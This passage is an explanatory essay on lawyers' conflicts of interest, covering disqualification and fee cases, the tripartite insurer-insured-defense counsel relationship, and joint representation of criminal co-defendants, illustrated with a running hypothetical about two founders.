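The requirement is not absolute. The North Carolina judge in *WP Church* raised the conflict himself. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber v. Risjord* (1981), a lawyer representing injured plaintiffs against a manufacturer of truck tire rims also did occasional work for the manufacturer's insurer. The insurer covered only some kinds of liability, and the manufacturer objected that he might frame the claims so that the insurer escaped paying. The manufacturer had never been his client, but the trial judge still ordered him to get consent from both the plaintiffs and the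 insurer, which he did. The U.S. Supreme Court resolved the case without deciding whether the manufacturer had standing.

### Presumptions, harm and delay

Ana can rely on the presumption in *T.C. Theatre* because Ben's suit concerns the same matter as the joint work. Courts differ on whether they must then disqualify the lawyer or should first weigh the harm to each side.

In Texas, whether a party seeking disqualification must prove prejudice depends on the ground for the motion. A party who proves only that a lawyer broke a conduct rule must also show that it will suffer prejudice if the lawyer stays on the case. The same is true if a lawyer innocently receives an opponent's privileged papers. But if the motion rests on the presumption that someone passed confidences to the other side, Texas courts do not consider harm.

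Courts that weigh the competing interests often disqualify the firm anyway. PLI, which runs training courses for lawyers, describes *Western Sugar v. Archer Daniels Midland* (2015), in which sugar producers sued makers of corn syrup. The producers' law firm merged with one that represented two of the defendants, and someone had accidentally left one of them off the client list during the merger talks. The producers' firm had spent more than 20,000 hours on the case and billed $12 million. The California federal court accepted that losing the firm would be a hardship for the producers, but found that only disqualification would preserve public trust in the bar.

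A party that waits too long to seek disqualification can forfeit the objection, because it could otherwise save the motion until just before trial. Texas courts ask whether the party intentionally gave up a right it knew it had. A two-month delay is acceptable if the party was investigating, but an unexplained delay of a year is too long.

### *In re Zaidi*

In *In re Adeel Zaidi, A.K. Chagla and Prestige Consulting*, decided in April 2026, Justice Devine applied the strict version of the Texas rule to a lawsuit that began in 2009. A legal assistant had spent two years working for the lawyer of one of the plaintiffs, Pankaj Shah. She drafted documents, attended strategy meetings and took part in several hundred privileged communications. In 2011 she moved to Hicks Thomas, a firm with no involvement in the case.

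The plaintiffs won at trial. The defendants then hired a new lawyer, Robin Harrison, who got the judgment reversed in 2016 and joined Hicks Thomas the same year. The firm checked him for conflicts but did not track its legal assistants' previous work. Between 2017 and 2022, the assistant helped him with the case thirteen times, usually when his own assistant was away. In March 2022 she filed two documents, and the court's automatic notices carried her name. Shah's side recognized the name in January 2023 and moved to disqualify Harrison and the firm that March.

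In Texas, courts conclusively presume that an assistant in this position learned confidences at the first firm. They also presume that she shared them at the second, unless that firm proves that it told her not to work on matters from her old job and took other reasonable steps, such as formal screening. Hicks Thomas had no evidence that it gave her this instruction. Harrison testified that she had told him nothing, and Devine saw no reason to doubt him, but such denials cannot rebut the presumption because the former client has no way to test them.

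The defendants asked for an exception for trivial cases because the assistant had done little, years had passed, and the case had already gone to trial once. Devine refused because giving an instruction takes a firm almost no effort and a clear rule prevents disputes over degrees of risk. The firm could have given the instruction at any time before the assistant first worked on the case in 2017.

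The court denied relief, and the defendants lost the lawyer who had won them a new trial, though nobody showed that any confidential information had been disclosed. The ruling gives firms a strong reason to instruct their staff, but it is hard on the clients, who had no say in how Hicks Thomas trained its employees. The defendants' only real argument against disqualification was that the plaintiffs should have read the notices sooner. According to SCOTXblog's *The e-filing notices that led to a law firm's disqualification*, that argument might have succeeded if the assistant had once worked for the plaintiffs' current lawyers, who would have known her name.

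### Waiting until after trial to appeal

In federal courts, a party generally cannot appeal until the trial court enters final judgment. A narrow exception covers an order that conclusively decides a question, concerns an important issue completely separate from the merits, and would be effectively unreviewable after judgment.

In *Firestone*, the manufacturer tried to use this exception after the judge let the plaintiffs' lawyer stay. The Supreme Court refused because an appeals court could order a new trial if keeping the lawyer proved to be a harmful mistake. In *Richardson-Merrell Inc. v. Koller* (1985), the Court extended the refusal to orders that remove a lawyer. The trial judge in that birth-defects suit had removed a Los Angeles firm for misconduct, including releasing excluded evidence to a newspaper shortly before trial. The majority reasoned that if a client need not show harm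 to reverse a wrongful removal, a court can review the removal equally well after trial. If the client must show harm, the majority said, the court cannot assess it until after the trial.

Justice Stevens dissented because he thought a client is harmed as soon as the court removes their lawyer, and that showing later that the change of lawyer affected the result would be "virtually impossible". Justice Brennan joined the majority on the understanding that appeals courts would be willing to set aside verdicts after a wrongful removal. He thought this might also discourage abusive motions, since a party who won one could later lose its verdict.

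Stevens seems right about what happens in practice. Few litigants will pay for a whole trial to find out whether they were entitled to their first lawyer, so removing a lawyer affects how the parties bargain. Suppose it is arguable whether the founders' old lawyer has a conflict in the investor's tax claim against Ana. If the investor expects to recover $100,000 and would pay that lawyer $30,000 to finish the case, any settlement above $70,000 is worth taking. If the judge removes the lawyer and a replacement charges $25,000 to learn the case, the investor should accept anything above $45,000. A motion with a 40% chance of success could therefore be worth up to $10,000 to Ana, more than the $8,000 it costs her, even if she has no secrets to protect.

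If the judge wrongly denies the motion, Ana must either settle or go through the trial with her former lawyer on the other side.

The majority in *Koller* shared the worry about tactical motions, though none of the opinions included a figure for how often parties file or win them. The majority thought that allowing an immediate appeal of every order removing a lawyer would cause more delay than it prevented. In *Koller*, the appeals court had halted the case while it reviewed the order, and more than seventeen months passed between the removal and the Supreme Court's ruling.

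A trial judge can still certify the question for early appeal, and an appeals court can intervene by a writ of mandamus in exceptional cases. A party who fails to remove a lawyer can also ask for a milder remedy, such as an order restricting the lawyer's use of confidential information. Texas state courts grant mandamus more readily, to correct clear errors, because they consider an appeal after trial inadequate when a judge wrongly removes a lawyer. *Zaidi* reached the state's highest court this way, but the ruling came three years after the motion.

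### *Sheppard Mullin v. J-M*

The most instructive case on waivers and fees is the California Supreme Court's *Sheppard, Mullin, Richter & Hampton, LLP v. J-M Manufacturing Company, Inc.* (2018). A whistleblower had sued J-M on behalf of about 200 public bodies, alleging that it had misrepresented the strength of its plastic pipe. The claims exceeded $1 billion. In early 2010, J-M asked Sheppard Mullin to take over its defense.

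The firm's conflict check found that one of the public bodies, the South Tahoe utility district, was a client. A partner had advised it on employment matters since at least 2002, most recently a few months earlier. South Tahoe had signed a broad waiver allowing the firm to oppose it in unrelated cases, and the firm's general counsel concluded that the waiver was enough. On March 4, J-M signed a similar waiver, which covered conflicts with the firm's current and future clients. J-M's general counsel edited other parts of the agreement but did not change the waiver. The firm told neither client about the other, and within weeks it was working for South Tahoe again.

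South Tahoe's lawyers in the pipe case noticed the conflict and complained in March 2011. The firm pointed to the waiver, but South Tahoe moved to disqualify the firm, and the federal court granted the motion in July, six months before the scheduled trial. By then the firm had worked about 10,000 hours for J-M, compared with about 12 for South Tahoe over the previous year. According to PLI, South Tahoe had bought less than 0.04% of the pipe J-M sold in California. The firm proposed splitting off South Tahoe's claims or letting J-M hire a separate lawyer for them, but the court removed the firm from the whole case.

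J-M had paid the firm about $2.7 million and refused to pay another $1.2 million. Arbitrators awarded the firm more than $1.3 million, finding that the conflict had not harmed J-M. The California Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that J-M's waiver was ineffective because the firm had asked J-M to accept current conflicts while concealing one it knew about. It did not matter that J-M was large and had a general counsel, because even a sophisticated client cannot see a law firm's list of other clients. Without valid consent, the whole engagement agreement was unenforceable, including the arbitration clause.

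The court expressly left open whether a blanket waiver can cover conflicts that arise later. A federal court in Texas had enforced one in *Galderma* (2013) against a global company with its own general counsel, but said that a lawyer may not hide a known conflict from any client. The court in *Western Sugar* found a similar clause too open-ended. A more specific clause may not cover the conflict that arises. Johnson & Johnson had agreed that Blank Rome could act against it in certain patent disputes. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York held that this did not let the firm oppose a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary in a contract dispute over an online store.

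Suppose the firm negotiating Ana's studio lease had included a blanket conflict waiver in her engagement letter. If the firm already knew that the bank wanted to sue her, the waiver would fail under *Sheppard Mullin*. If the conflict with the bank arose later, the waiver would still be weak, because Ana rarely uses lawyers and had no independent advice about signing it.

The justices disagreed about the fees. A lawyer without a valid contract can sometimes recover the reasonable value of the work, but the lower appeals court had held that an improperly waived conflict always bars that recovery. The majority sent the question back to the trial court and required the firm to prove that its violation was neither willful nor egregious. Any award would ordinarily have to be less than the contract price. The firm could argue that it had honestly relied on the waivers and had never acted against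 J-M. Justice Chin would have given the firm nothing for the work because it knew about South Tahoe when J-M signed.

Chin's rule would have given J-M 10,000 hours of legal work whose quality it did not dispute. The majority's flexibility seems fairer, but it weakens the deterrent. If a firm expects to keep the reasonable value of its work after being caught, it risks little more than its profit by staying silent about a conflict. The majority therefore told trial courts not to make awards that would undermine the incentive to follow the rules.

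### Fees, damages and discipline

Lawyers can also lose fees when no one has moved to disqualify them. After an explosion at a chemical plant killed 23 workers, five lawyers represented 126 plaintiffs, settled their cases for $190 million and collected $60 million in fees. According to Quimbee's summary of *Burrow v. Arce*, 49 of the clients then sued the lawyers for breach of fiduciary duty, among other claims. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Burrow v. Arce* (Hecht, 1999) that lawyers may have to give up some or all of their fee for such a breach even if it caused the client no loss. The judge, not a jury, decides how much they give up.

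Section 37 of the Restatement reserves fee forfeiture for a "clear and serious" violation. The court considers how grave and willful the violation was, when it happened, how it affected the value of the work, what harm it threatened or caused, and whether other remedies are adequate. In *Jeffry v. Pounds*, a 1977 California case, a firm was handling a man's injury claim when another of its lawyers began representing his wife in their divorce, without his consent. The firm lost its fee for all work on his claim after it took the divorce case.

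Suppose the founders' lawyer keeps Ben's secret, continues drafting, and earns $2,000 of the $8,000 fee after Ben's call. Ana finds out before she signs anything. She has probably lost too little to justify a malpractice suit, but a court could make the lawyer return the $2,000 or more.

If she had signed and invested her $200,000, a damages claim would matter much more. She would have to prove that the lawyer's silence caused her loss, for instance that she would not have invested if she had known about the job. This can be difficult. The clients in the Massachusetts case showed that their firm had mishandled their consent but still lost on causation. J-M agreed during the arbitration not to claim the cost of replacing its lawyers, which left its demand for the fees as its main remedy.

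Disciplinary authorities can reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer without proof that the client lost anything. Most states discipline individual lawyers rather than firms, and the client usually gets no compensation.

| Penalty | Who mainly pays | What it deters |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualification | The lawyer's present client, who needs a new lawyer; the firm loses future fees | Taking a case against someone likely to object |
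| Fee forfeiture | The firm, ordinarily up to the amount of its fee | Hiding a conflict and continuing to bill |
| Damages | The firm or its insurer | Conflicts likely to cost a client a lot of money |
| Discipline | The individual lawyer | Conflicts serious enough for someone to report |

Disqualification is the only one of these penalties that falls mainly on another client. That is fair to Ben, who signed the engagement letter that ruled the case out. But J-M could not have known about South Tahoe, and the defendants in *Zaidi* could not have known where a legal assistant had worked in 2009. In such cases, the firm should at least pay for the replacement lawyer to learn the case.

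## Insurer, insured and defense counsel

Ana and Ben chose to share a lawyer and agreed on the terms, but a business with liability insurance may share a lawyer with its insurer without having discussed it. Suppose some of the repair firms whose records leaked from the founders' company sue it for $3 million. The company's insurer hires, pays and instructs a lawyer, who appears in court for the company alone. Lawyers call this three-way arrangement the tripartite relationship.

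### What the policy provides

Liability insurance covers what the policyholder (the insured) owes to other people. The insurer normally has a duty to defend, which means providing a lawyer if the lawsuit alleges something the policy would cover, even if the allegations are baseless. It also has a duty to indemnify, or pay a settlement or judgment up to the policy limit. The founders' company has a limit of $1 million, so a $3 million judgment would leave it owing $2 million.

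In exchange for paying for the defense, the insurer usually chooses the lawyer, directs the defense and decides whether to settle. Insurers want this control because they are spending their own money, and an insured who pays nothing toward the defense has little reason to limit its cost. The danger is that the insurer will save money at the insured's expense. Under Model Rule 1.8(f), a lawyer may take payment from someone other than the client only if the client gives informed consent, the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the lawyer protects the client's confidences.

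### One client or two

State courts disagree about whether the insurer is defense counsel's client along with the policyholder. Nevada ethics opinions spanning nearly 20 years had treated the policyholder as the only client, according to Stempel's *The Relationship Between Defense Counsel, Policyholders, and Insurers* (2007). The Nevada Supreme Court then recognized the insurer as a client too in *Nevada Yellow Cab Corp. v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2007).

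An insurer hired a law firm to defend Yellow Cab after a road accident, and an associate at the firm, Denise Osmond, worked on the case for years. The insurer then replaced the firm without Yellow Cab's consent. Shortly before trial, the injured woman offered to settle for the policy limit of $500,000, and the insurer refused. The first days of trial went badly, and the case settled for $1.3 million, of which Yellow Cab had to pay $500,000. Yellow Cab sued the insurer for bad faith and hired the firm where Osmond now worked.

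The court held that, unless there is a conflict, a lawyer hired by an insurer represents both the insurer and the insured, with the insured as the primary client. The insurer was therefore Osmond's former client, and the new suit concerned the claim she had handled for it. The court let the order disqualifying her firm stand, so the insured lost its chosen lawyers even though the rule treats it as the primary client. Chief Justice Maupin, who agreed with the result, called it a close case, partly because the insurer had waited two years to file its motion.

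Montana's highest court took the opposite view in *In Re the Rules of Professional Conduct* (Leaphart, 2000), holding that the insured is the defense lawyer's only client because potential conflicts exist throughout the relationship.

In Texas, whether the defense lawyer also represents the insurer depends on the contract between them. Lawyers often count Texas as a one-client state, but this overstates the decision they usually cite, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Traver* (1998), where the court said that the lawyer owes "unqualified loyalty" to the insured. Hecht (2008) wrote in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. American Home Assurance Co* that the court had never held that the lawyer cannot represent both insurer and insured.

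Arizona's Supreme Court rejected any automatic rule on whether defense counsel represents both the insurer and the insured. *Paradigm Insurance Company v. The Langerman Law Offices* (Feldman, 2001) records that one brief counted 34 of 40 states as treating both as clients, but the opposing lawyers disputed almost half of the 34. All four courts agree that the lawyer must protect the insured if the insurer's and insured's interests conflict. Ana and Ben's lawyer, by contrast, may not put either of them first.

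### An offer just under the limit

Suppose the repair firms offer to settle for $950,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a jury would award them either $3 million or nothing, and ignore the cost of the trial. The table shows how much each side would pay on average if the case went to trial.

| Chance of losing | Insurer | Company | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
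| 60% | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 96% | $960,000 | $1,920,000 | $2,880,000 |

Settling would cost the insurer $950,000 and the company nothing. An insurer that considered only its own money would refuse unless the chance of losing at trial was above 95%. For the insurer and the company together, settling is cheaper once that chance passes about 32%. Between those figures, refusing saves the insurer money on average but puts most of the risk on the company. At 60%, refusing saves the insurer an average of $350,000 and costs the company an average of $1.2 million.

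The company's preference is not a good guide either. It would want to accept even with a 5% chance of losing, because the insurer would be paying.

Courts make the insurer responsible for the whole judgment if it unreasonably refuses an offer within the limit. Texas calls this the *Stowers* duty, after a 1929 case. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* (2019) bases the test on what a reasonable insurer would do if it alone had to pay the full judgment. If the chance of a $3 million judgment is 60%, that insurer would compare $950,000 with $1.8 million and settle. If the chance is 20%, it would compare $950,000 with $600,000 and could reasonably refuse. The company would then face a 20% chance of owing $2 million, with no claim against the insurer for refusing.

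This rule still leaves the defense lawyer in a difficult position, because the 60% estimate usually comes from the lawyer. An insurer that wants to go to trial would prefer a low estimate in the file, and the company would prefer a high one. The lawyer should give both the same honest estimate and tell the company about every settlement offer. In *Jessen v. O'Daniel*, a 1962 federal case that Leaphart discusses, the insurer's lawyer did not pass on all the offers, and the judge found that the case would probably have settled if he had.

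If the company also wants to send the insurer a letter demanding that it accept the settlement offer, it should hire its own lawyer to write it, because a lawyer who represents both cannot make that demand for one client against the other. Feldman points to another solution, which is for the insurer to commit to offering the limit or waiving it. Until it does, the potential conflict is substantial when the likely damages are far above the limit. If the insurer promises to pay any judgment in full, the company no longer has $2 million at stake.

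Sometimes the insured, rather than the insurer, wants a trial. A doctor accused of malpractice may prefer to risk one because any settlement payment is reported to a national database that hospitals and insurers can consult.

### A fact that would defeat the cover

Suppose Ben stated on the insurance application that the company knew of no security flaws. He now tells the defense lawyer that the support engineer had warned him about one a month before he applied. If the insurer finds out, it may be able to cancel the policy and pay nothing.

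Under the sharing term in the founders' letter, a lawyer would have to pass on a fact this important to the other client. In insurance defense, courts require the lawyer to withhold it. The leading Arizona case, *Parsons v. Continental National American Group*, described by Gordon (1976), arose after 14-year-old Michael Smithey brutally assaulted three neighbors. His family's policy had a $25,000 limit and excluded injuries caused by intentional acts. The insurer's own investigator concluded that Michael had probably not been in control of his senses, which would have favored coverage. The neighbors sued and offered to settle for $22,500, which the insurer called "completely unrealistic".

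The lawyer the insurer had hired to defend Michael then obtained the boy's confidential file from a juvenile institution and told the insurer it showed that Michael knew what he was doing. He later interviewed Michael and reported that his acts were "willful and criminal". At trial the defense offered no evidence, and the judge entered judgment against Michael for $50,000. When the neighbors tried to collect from the insurer, the same lawyer represented it and won by arguing that the assault was intentional.

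The Arizona Supreme Court reversed, holding that the lawyer should have told the insurer he could no longer represent it once he learned anything that could hurt Michael's coverage. Because the lawyer had used Michael's trust to build a case against him, the insurer could not rely on the exclusion. It had to pay the full $50,000, twice the policy limit, because it had also failed to negotiate a settlement in good faith. The insurer's belief that the policy did not apply did not justify refusing the offer.

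The insurer had a reasonable complaint, since it ended up paying for an assault it had never agreed to cover, but it could have investigated Michael's state of mind without using his lawyer. That answer is less satisfying when a company has lied on its application, because Ben's statement may have led the insurer to sell the policy. Even so, letting defense lawyers report suspected lies would discourage insureds from being frank, and an insurer that suspects Ben can hire a separate lawyer to investigate.

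### Who can see the defense file

Unlike ordinary co-clients, an insured and its insurer do not have equal access to each other's communications with the lawyer. Under the Liability Insurance Restatement, the insurer has no right to the insured's privileged or confidential information if the insurer could use it to benefit itself at the insured's expense. Insureds, however, often get access to the insurer's side of the file. Montana's court has noted decisions from other jurisdictions that gave insureds the entire claim file in suits over failure to settle, because the insurer had created the file mainly on the insured's behalf.

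The privilege generally applies against outsiders such as the repair firms whether or not the insurer is a client. Feldman reasons that an insurer who is not a client is still the insured's agent in handling the defense, so its communications with the lawyer generally get the same protection as the insured's. However, the privilege does not cover everything an insured tells its insurer. In *Linde Thomson* (1993), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the privilege can cover statements made to get legal advice on a specific claim or to help the defense lawyer prepare, but not statements made to get insurance. If Ben emails the insurer only to ask whether a leak would be covered, the repair firms can probably obtain the email.

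### Reservation of rights and independent counsel

An insurer that doubts whether a claim is covered usually sends a reservation of rights, a letter agreeing to defend the suit while keeping the right to refuse payment later. Some insurers send these letters as a routine precaution. Hecht concluded that such a letter ordinarily does not create a conflict by itself and only indicates that one may arise.

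A conflict can arise even if the lawyer keeps every secret. Suppose the policy covers careless leaks and excludes deliberate ones, and the repair firms allege both that the company failed to protect the records and that Ben sold them. Both the company and the insurer want to win outright, but if they lose, the company needs the jury to find carelessness, while the insurer is better off if the jury finds that Ben sold the records. The lawyer could influence which finding the jury makes just by choosing which witnesses to question hardest.

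In *San Diego Navy Federal Credit Union v. Cumis Insurance Society* (1984), a credit union hired its own lawyers after its insurer reserved the right not to pay for some of the claims against it. The insurer paid the first bills and then stopped. A California appeals court ordered it to pay, holding that the conflict of interest between insurer and insured entitled the credit union to independent counsel, meaning a lawyer chosen by the insured and paid by the insurer.

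California's legislature adopted a narrower version in section 2860 of the Civil Code. A conflict may exist if the insurer reserves its rights on an issue and the lawyer it hired could control the outcome of that issue. Neither a claim above the policy limit nor a claim for punitive damages creates a conflict by itself. The insurer can require the independent lawyer to have at least five years of civil litigation experience, and it has to pay only the rates it actually pays for similar cases in the area. If the independent lawyer charges $400 an hour, the insurer normally pays $250, and the case takes 800 hours, the insured will owe $120,000. The independent lawyer must keep the insurer informed about the case, but may withhold privileged material relevant to the coverage dispute.

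Nevada adopted the *Cumis* rule in *State Farm v. Hansen* (2015). According to Locke Lord's *Independent Counsel Required* (2015), the court limited the right to independent counsel to cases of "actual conflict" and acknowledged that other states were divided. Duane Morris' *Nevada Supreme Court Holds That California Cumis Rule Applies in Nevada* (2015) reports that the court followed California in holding that a reservation of rights does not automatically create such a conflict.

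It can be hard to tell which reservations matter. If the insurer says the company paid its premium late, nothing the defense lawyer does in the leak case will affect that dispute. But if it says Ben knew about the flaw, the lawyer's work could greatly affect the coverage dispute, because the repair firms will also try to prove that he knew. Similarly, the Liability Insurance Restatement requires an independent defense when the lawsuit and the coverage dispute share facts that would let a lawyer defend the suit in a way that helps the insurer at the insured's expense.

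Courts that reject *Cumis*, including Hawaii's Supreme Court in 1998, reason mainly that the insured is the only client, so the lawyer has no conflict. Nevada's court reached the opposite result because it recognizes two clients. The one-client argument seems incomplete because, under Rule 1.7, a lawyer's own interests can also create a conflict, and a lawyer who hopes to get more cases from the insurer has such an interest.

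A better objection is that independent counsel can also steer the case. A lawyer loyal only to the company might put little effort into defeating the negligence claim, since the insurer would cover that liability. Section 2860 partly addresses this by letting the insurer's lawyer join independent counsel in the defense.

### Billing guidelines and staff lawyers

An insurer can also influence the defense through what it agrees to pay for. Suppose an expert witness would cost $40,000 and reduce the chance of losing the leak case from 60% to 57%. That would lower the insurer's expected liability by $30,000, which is less than the fee, so the insurer has a financial reason to refuse. But it would also lower the company's expected liability by $60,000, so hiring the expert would save the two together $90,000 before the fee.

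In the Montana case, one insurer's guidelines required defense lawyers to get a claims employee's consent before scheduling depositions, doing research, hiring experts or preparing motions. The insurers argued that they rarely refused, and that a lawyer who disagreed could do the work anyway. Leaphart thought it implausible that a threat not to pay would leave the lawyer's judgment unaffected. The court held that lawyers who submit to a prior-approval requirement violate their duties of independence and loyalty to the insured.

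The court also considered insurers that sent lawyers' bills to outside auditors. A detailed bill can reveal what the lawyer is researching and whom the lawyer has interviewed. The court required the insured's informed consent at the time of disclosure, because a person buying a policy cannot know what a future lawsuit will involve. The court warned that its ruling did not give lawyers a "blank check", and they could still send billing information to the insurer itself.

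Texas moved partly in the same direction. *SB 1654*, the House Research Organization's analysis of a 2001 state bill, cites a 2000 ethics opinion that lawyers would violate the rules if an insurer's guidelines controlled how they conducted the defense.

Some insurers use their own salaried lawyers to defend insureds. The Texas Supreme Court allowed this in 2008 if the insurer's and the insured's interests are "congruent" and the lawyer discloses who employs them. Kentucky and North Carolina prohibit it. By one estimate in the Texas case, staff lawyers were defending more than 10,000 cases in the state in September 2005, yet the committee opposing the practice could not cite any instance of harm. This is meaningful evidence against a total ban, but it may understate the problem, because an insured whose lawyer skipped a useful deposition will often never know that it would have helped.

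### Who can sue over a bad defense

If the defense lawyer makes a serious mistake, the insured can sue the lawyer. In *Traver*, the insured's estate also wanted to hold the insurer responsible. Two drivers in one collision had State Farm policies with $25,000 limits, and State Farm hired a separate lawyer for each. The jury put all the blame on one of the drivers, Mary Davidson, and the judgment against her was $375,000 plus interest. Her executor alleged that her lawyer had skipped key depositions, and that State Farm had arranged a weak defense for her to protect itself from liability to the other driver.

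The *Traver* court held that an insurer is not automatically liable for the malpractice of an independent lawyer it selects, because it has no right to control the details of the lawyer's work. The court did let the executor pursue claims about State Farm's own conduct. The malpractice rule seems right in principle, but it is hard on insureds whose insurers control those details in practice. Montana courts, by contrast, had held insurers responsible for defense lawyers' conduct when the policy gave the insurer absolute control.

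The insurer may also want to sue the lawyer. In the Arizona case, an insurer hired the Langerman firm to defend a doctor, and the firm failed to check whether the hospital's insurance also covered him. That insurance probably did cover him and should have paid first. A new lawyer later asked the hospital's insurer to take over, but it rejected the request as too late. The first insurer settled the claim within its policy limit, so the doctor lost nothing. Langerman argued that it owed the insurer no duty because the doctor was its only client.

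Feldman rejected that argument without deciding whether the insurer was a client. A lawyer hired by an insurer owes it a duty of care when its interests coincide with the insured's, since both normally benefit from the lawyer's work. Without that duty, the insurer would have no remedy for a mistake that cost only it money. The court did not decide whether the firm had been negligent.

Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result on different grounds in *Arch Insurance Co. v. Kubicki Draper, LLP* (Polston, 2021). An accounting firm's insurer settled a malpractice claim for $3.5 million, within the policy limit, according to the law firm Traub Lieberman. Wiley's *Florida Supreme Court Allows Defending Insurer To Pursue Malpractice Action Against Defense Counsel* reports the insurer's allegation that the settlement cost much more because the defense lawyers did not argue in time that the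 claim was too old. The court allowed the insurer to sue because the policy gave it the insured's rights against others (subrogation). An insurer in Florida therefore needs to check its policy wording, whereas the duty in Arizona does not depend on a subrogation clause.

### Can the policy decide who the client is?

Charles Silver and Kent Syverud argued in *The Professional Responsibilities of Insurance Defense Lawyers* (1995) that contracts should settle most of these questions. The policy determines what defense the insured has bought, and the lawyer's retainer agreement determines whom the lawyer represents. If an insured has paid for a defense that the insurer controls, the lawyer does not betray the insured by following the insurer's reasonable instructions. Controlling defense costs also benefits insureds as a group by holding down premiums.

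The Montana court called it a "deeply flawed premise" that insurers and insureds could use a contract to avoid the conduct rules. The insurers had argued that most cases settle within the policy limit and that the two sides' interests usually coincide. Leaphart replied that nobody knows whether this is true of a particular case until the case is over.

The contract argument is persuasive about ordinary spending. Ana and Ben could have bought a more expensive policy with a higher limit, and they cannot expect the insurer to pay for every expert they would like. The argument is much weaker for confidential information that affects coverage and for settlement offers near the policy limit, where the insurer can gain directly at the company's expense. A clause the founders accepted years before the leak could hardly count as informed consent to a lawyer reporting Ben's statements to the insurer.

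A defense lawyer can improve on the policy by writing to the company as soon as the insurer assigns the case. The letter should state whether the insurer is also a client, what the insurer controls, how much the company could owe above the limit, and that the lawyer will not report facts to the insurer that could defeat coverage. The company still has less freedom to choose than Ana and Ben had with their founders' agreement, because it may have to pay for its own defense if it turns down the insurer's lawyer without a conflict that justifies independent counsel.

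## One lawyer for several criminal defendants

Co-defendants in a criminal case both want to win, as an insurer and its insured usually do, but the prosecutor can offer one defendant a lighter sentence for helping to convict the other.

Suppose a federal prosecutor charges Ana and Ben with conspiring to steal their former employer's source code, and they hire one lawyer. If neither testifies, each has a 30% chance of a five-year sentence, or 1.5 years on average. The prosecutor offers each a six-month sentence for testifying against the other. If only one testifies, the other has a 90% chance of the five-year sentence, or 4.5 years on average. If both testify, each gets two years, because their testimony is worth less to the prosecutor.

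| | Ben stays silent | Ben testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays silent | 1.5 years each | Ana 4.5 years, Ben 0.5 |
| Ana testifies | Ana 0.5 years, Ben 4.5 | 2 years each |

Ana gets less time by testifying, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. But if both testify, they serve two years each, which is longer than if both had stayed silent. Sharing a lawyer helps them stay silent, because neither has a separate lawyer bargaining in private. Justice Frankfurter made a similar point in 1942 when he wrote that a common defense "often gives strength against a common attack."

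Now suppose the prosecutor wants only Ana's testimony and offers Ben nothing. Ana no longer has to fear that Ben will testify, and accepting would cut her average sentence from 1.5 years to six months. A lawyer representing only Ana would probably recommend the deal, or try to get her probation. The joint lawyer has to tell her about the offer but cannot advise her to take it, because her testimony would raise Ben's average sentence to 4.5 years. The lawyer also cannot advise her to refuse, because that would protect Ben and hurt her.

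If the offer were two years, Ana would do better to refuse it, but sharing a lawyer might still have hurt her, because a lawyer of her own might have bargained the two years down to six months. Civil co-defendants who agree not to blame each other may know what they are giving up, but Ana cannot easily know how much leniency her testimony could get her until someone has tried to negotiate for it.

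Many defense lawyers refuse to represent co-defendants. In *Cuyler v. Sullivan* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1978 survey by Lowenthal, which found that 70% of responding public defender offices had a strong policy against joint representation and 49% never did it. The Court thought private lawyers might be less careful. The survey's figures are old, and they measure offices' policies rather than how often lawyers represent co-defendants. Appeals also do not show how jointly represented defendants fare overall, because defendants who were acquitted have nothing to appeal.

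### *Glasser v. United States*

The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution guarantees criminal defendants the assistance of a lawyer. A defendant can use this guarantee to overturn a conviction if a shared lawyer's conflict of interest was serious enough, whether or not anyone disciplines the lawyer under Rule 1.7.

In *Glasser v. United States*, Justice Murphy (1942) wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in the case of five men convicted of conspiring to defraud the government. According to Punch and Jurists' *Glasser v. U.S*, the government had accused them of taking payoffs to get criminal charges dismissed, and two of them were assistant U.S. attorneys who prosecuted illegal liquor cases. On the second day of the trial, one defendant, Kretske, fired his lawyer. The judge asked Glasser's lawyer, Stewart, to represent Kretske as well. Stewart warned that the jury might then link Glasser with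 Kretske, and Glasser objected, but the judge appointed Stewart anyway.

Stewart then did not cross-examine a witness who tied Glasser to the conspiracy. He also failed to object to evidence that the judge might have excluded. The Court blamed both lapses on his wish to protect Kretske and reversed Glasser's conviction without trying to measure the harm. It let Kretske's conviction stand.

The U.S. Supreme Court had also stressed how weak the evidence against Glasser was, so some lower courts thought that other defendants had to prove harm. In *Holloway v. Arkansas* (1978), the Court rejected that reading for defendants who object in time.

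### *Holloway v. Arkansas*

In June 1975, three men robbed a restaurant in Little Rock and raped two of its employees. The trial court appointed one public defender, Harold Hall, for all three defendants. Three weeks before the trial, Hall asked for separate lawyers because of a possible conflict of interest, and the judge refused. Hall asked again before jury selection, explaining that one or two of the defendants might testify and that he could not cross-examine them because of what they had told him in confidence. The judge refused again.

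All three defendants then decided to testify, against Hall's advice. When Hall said he could not question them, the judge told him to let each man tell his own story. One of them, Welch, told the jury that he had no speech ready and had expected questions. Holloway asked from his seat whether the defendants could object, and the judge replied that their lawyer would handle objections. The jury convicted all three on every count. Arkansas's highest court affirmed, partly because none of them had blamed another on the stand.

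The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that a judge who receives a warning like Hall's before trial must either appoint separate lawyers or find out whether the risk is too remote to require them. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that defense lawyers are best placed to recognize a conflict, and that Hall could not have explained much more without revealing confidences.

The Court made reversal automatic because a conflict does the most harm through what it keeps a lawyer from doing. One defendant, Campbell, had allegedly confessed to police that he stood guard with a rifle one flight of stairs away and took no part in the rapes. A lawyer representing only Campbell could have offered his testimony in exchange for a lesser charge. No trial record could show what those plea negotiations would have achieved.

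Justice Powell, dissenting, agreed that the judge should have held a hearing. But he would have upheld the convictions if the state could show that a conflict was unlikely to have hampered the defense, and he thought it had. Campbell had the same alibi as Welch, his half brother, and would have been guilty even as a lookout. Powell reviewed the record for what separate lawyers could have done at trial, so he didn't answer Burger's point about a deal for Campbell.

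Powell also worried that defense lawyers would now get separate counsel virtually on demand. Under the majority opinion, however, judges may still question the basis for a lawyer's request, as long as they do not improperly demand confidences, and may deal with late requests meant only to cause delay. When two South Carolina defendants who had shared a lawyer later asked how early an objection must come, Judge Chapman (1986) answered that timing is only one factor to consider.

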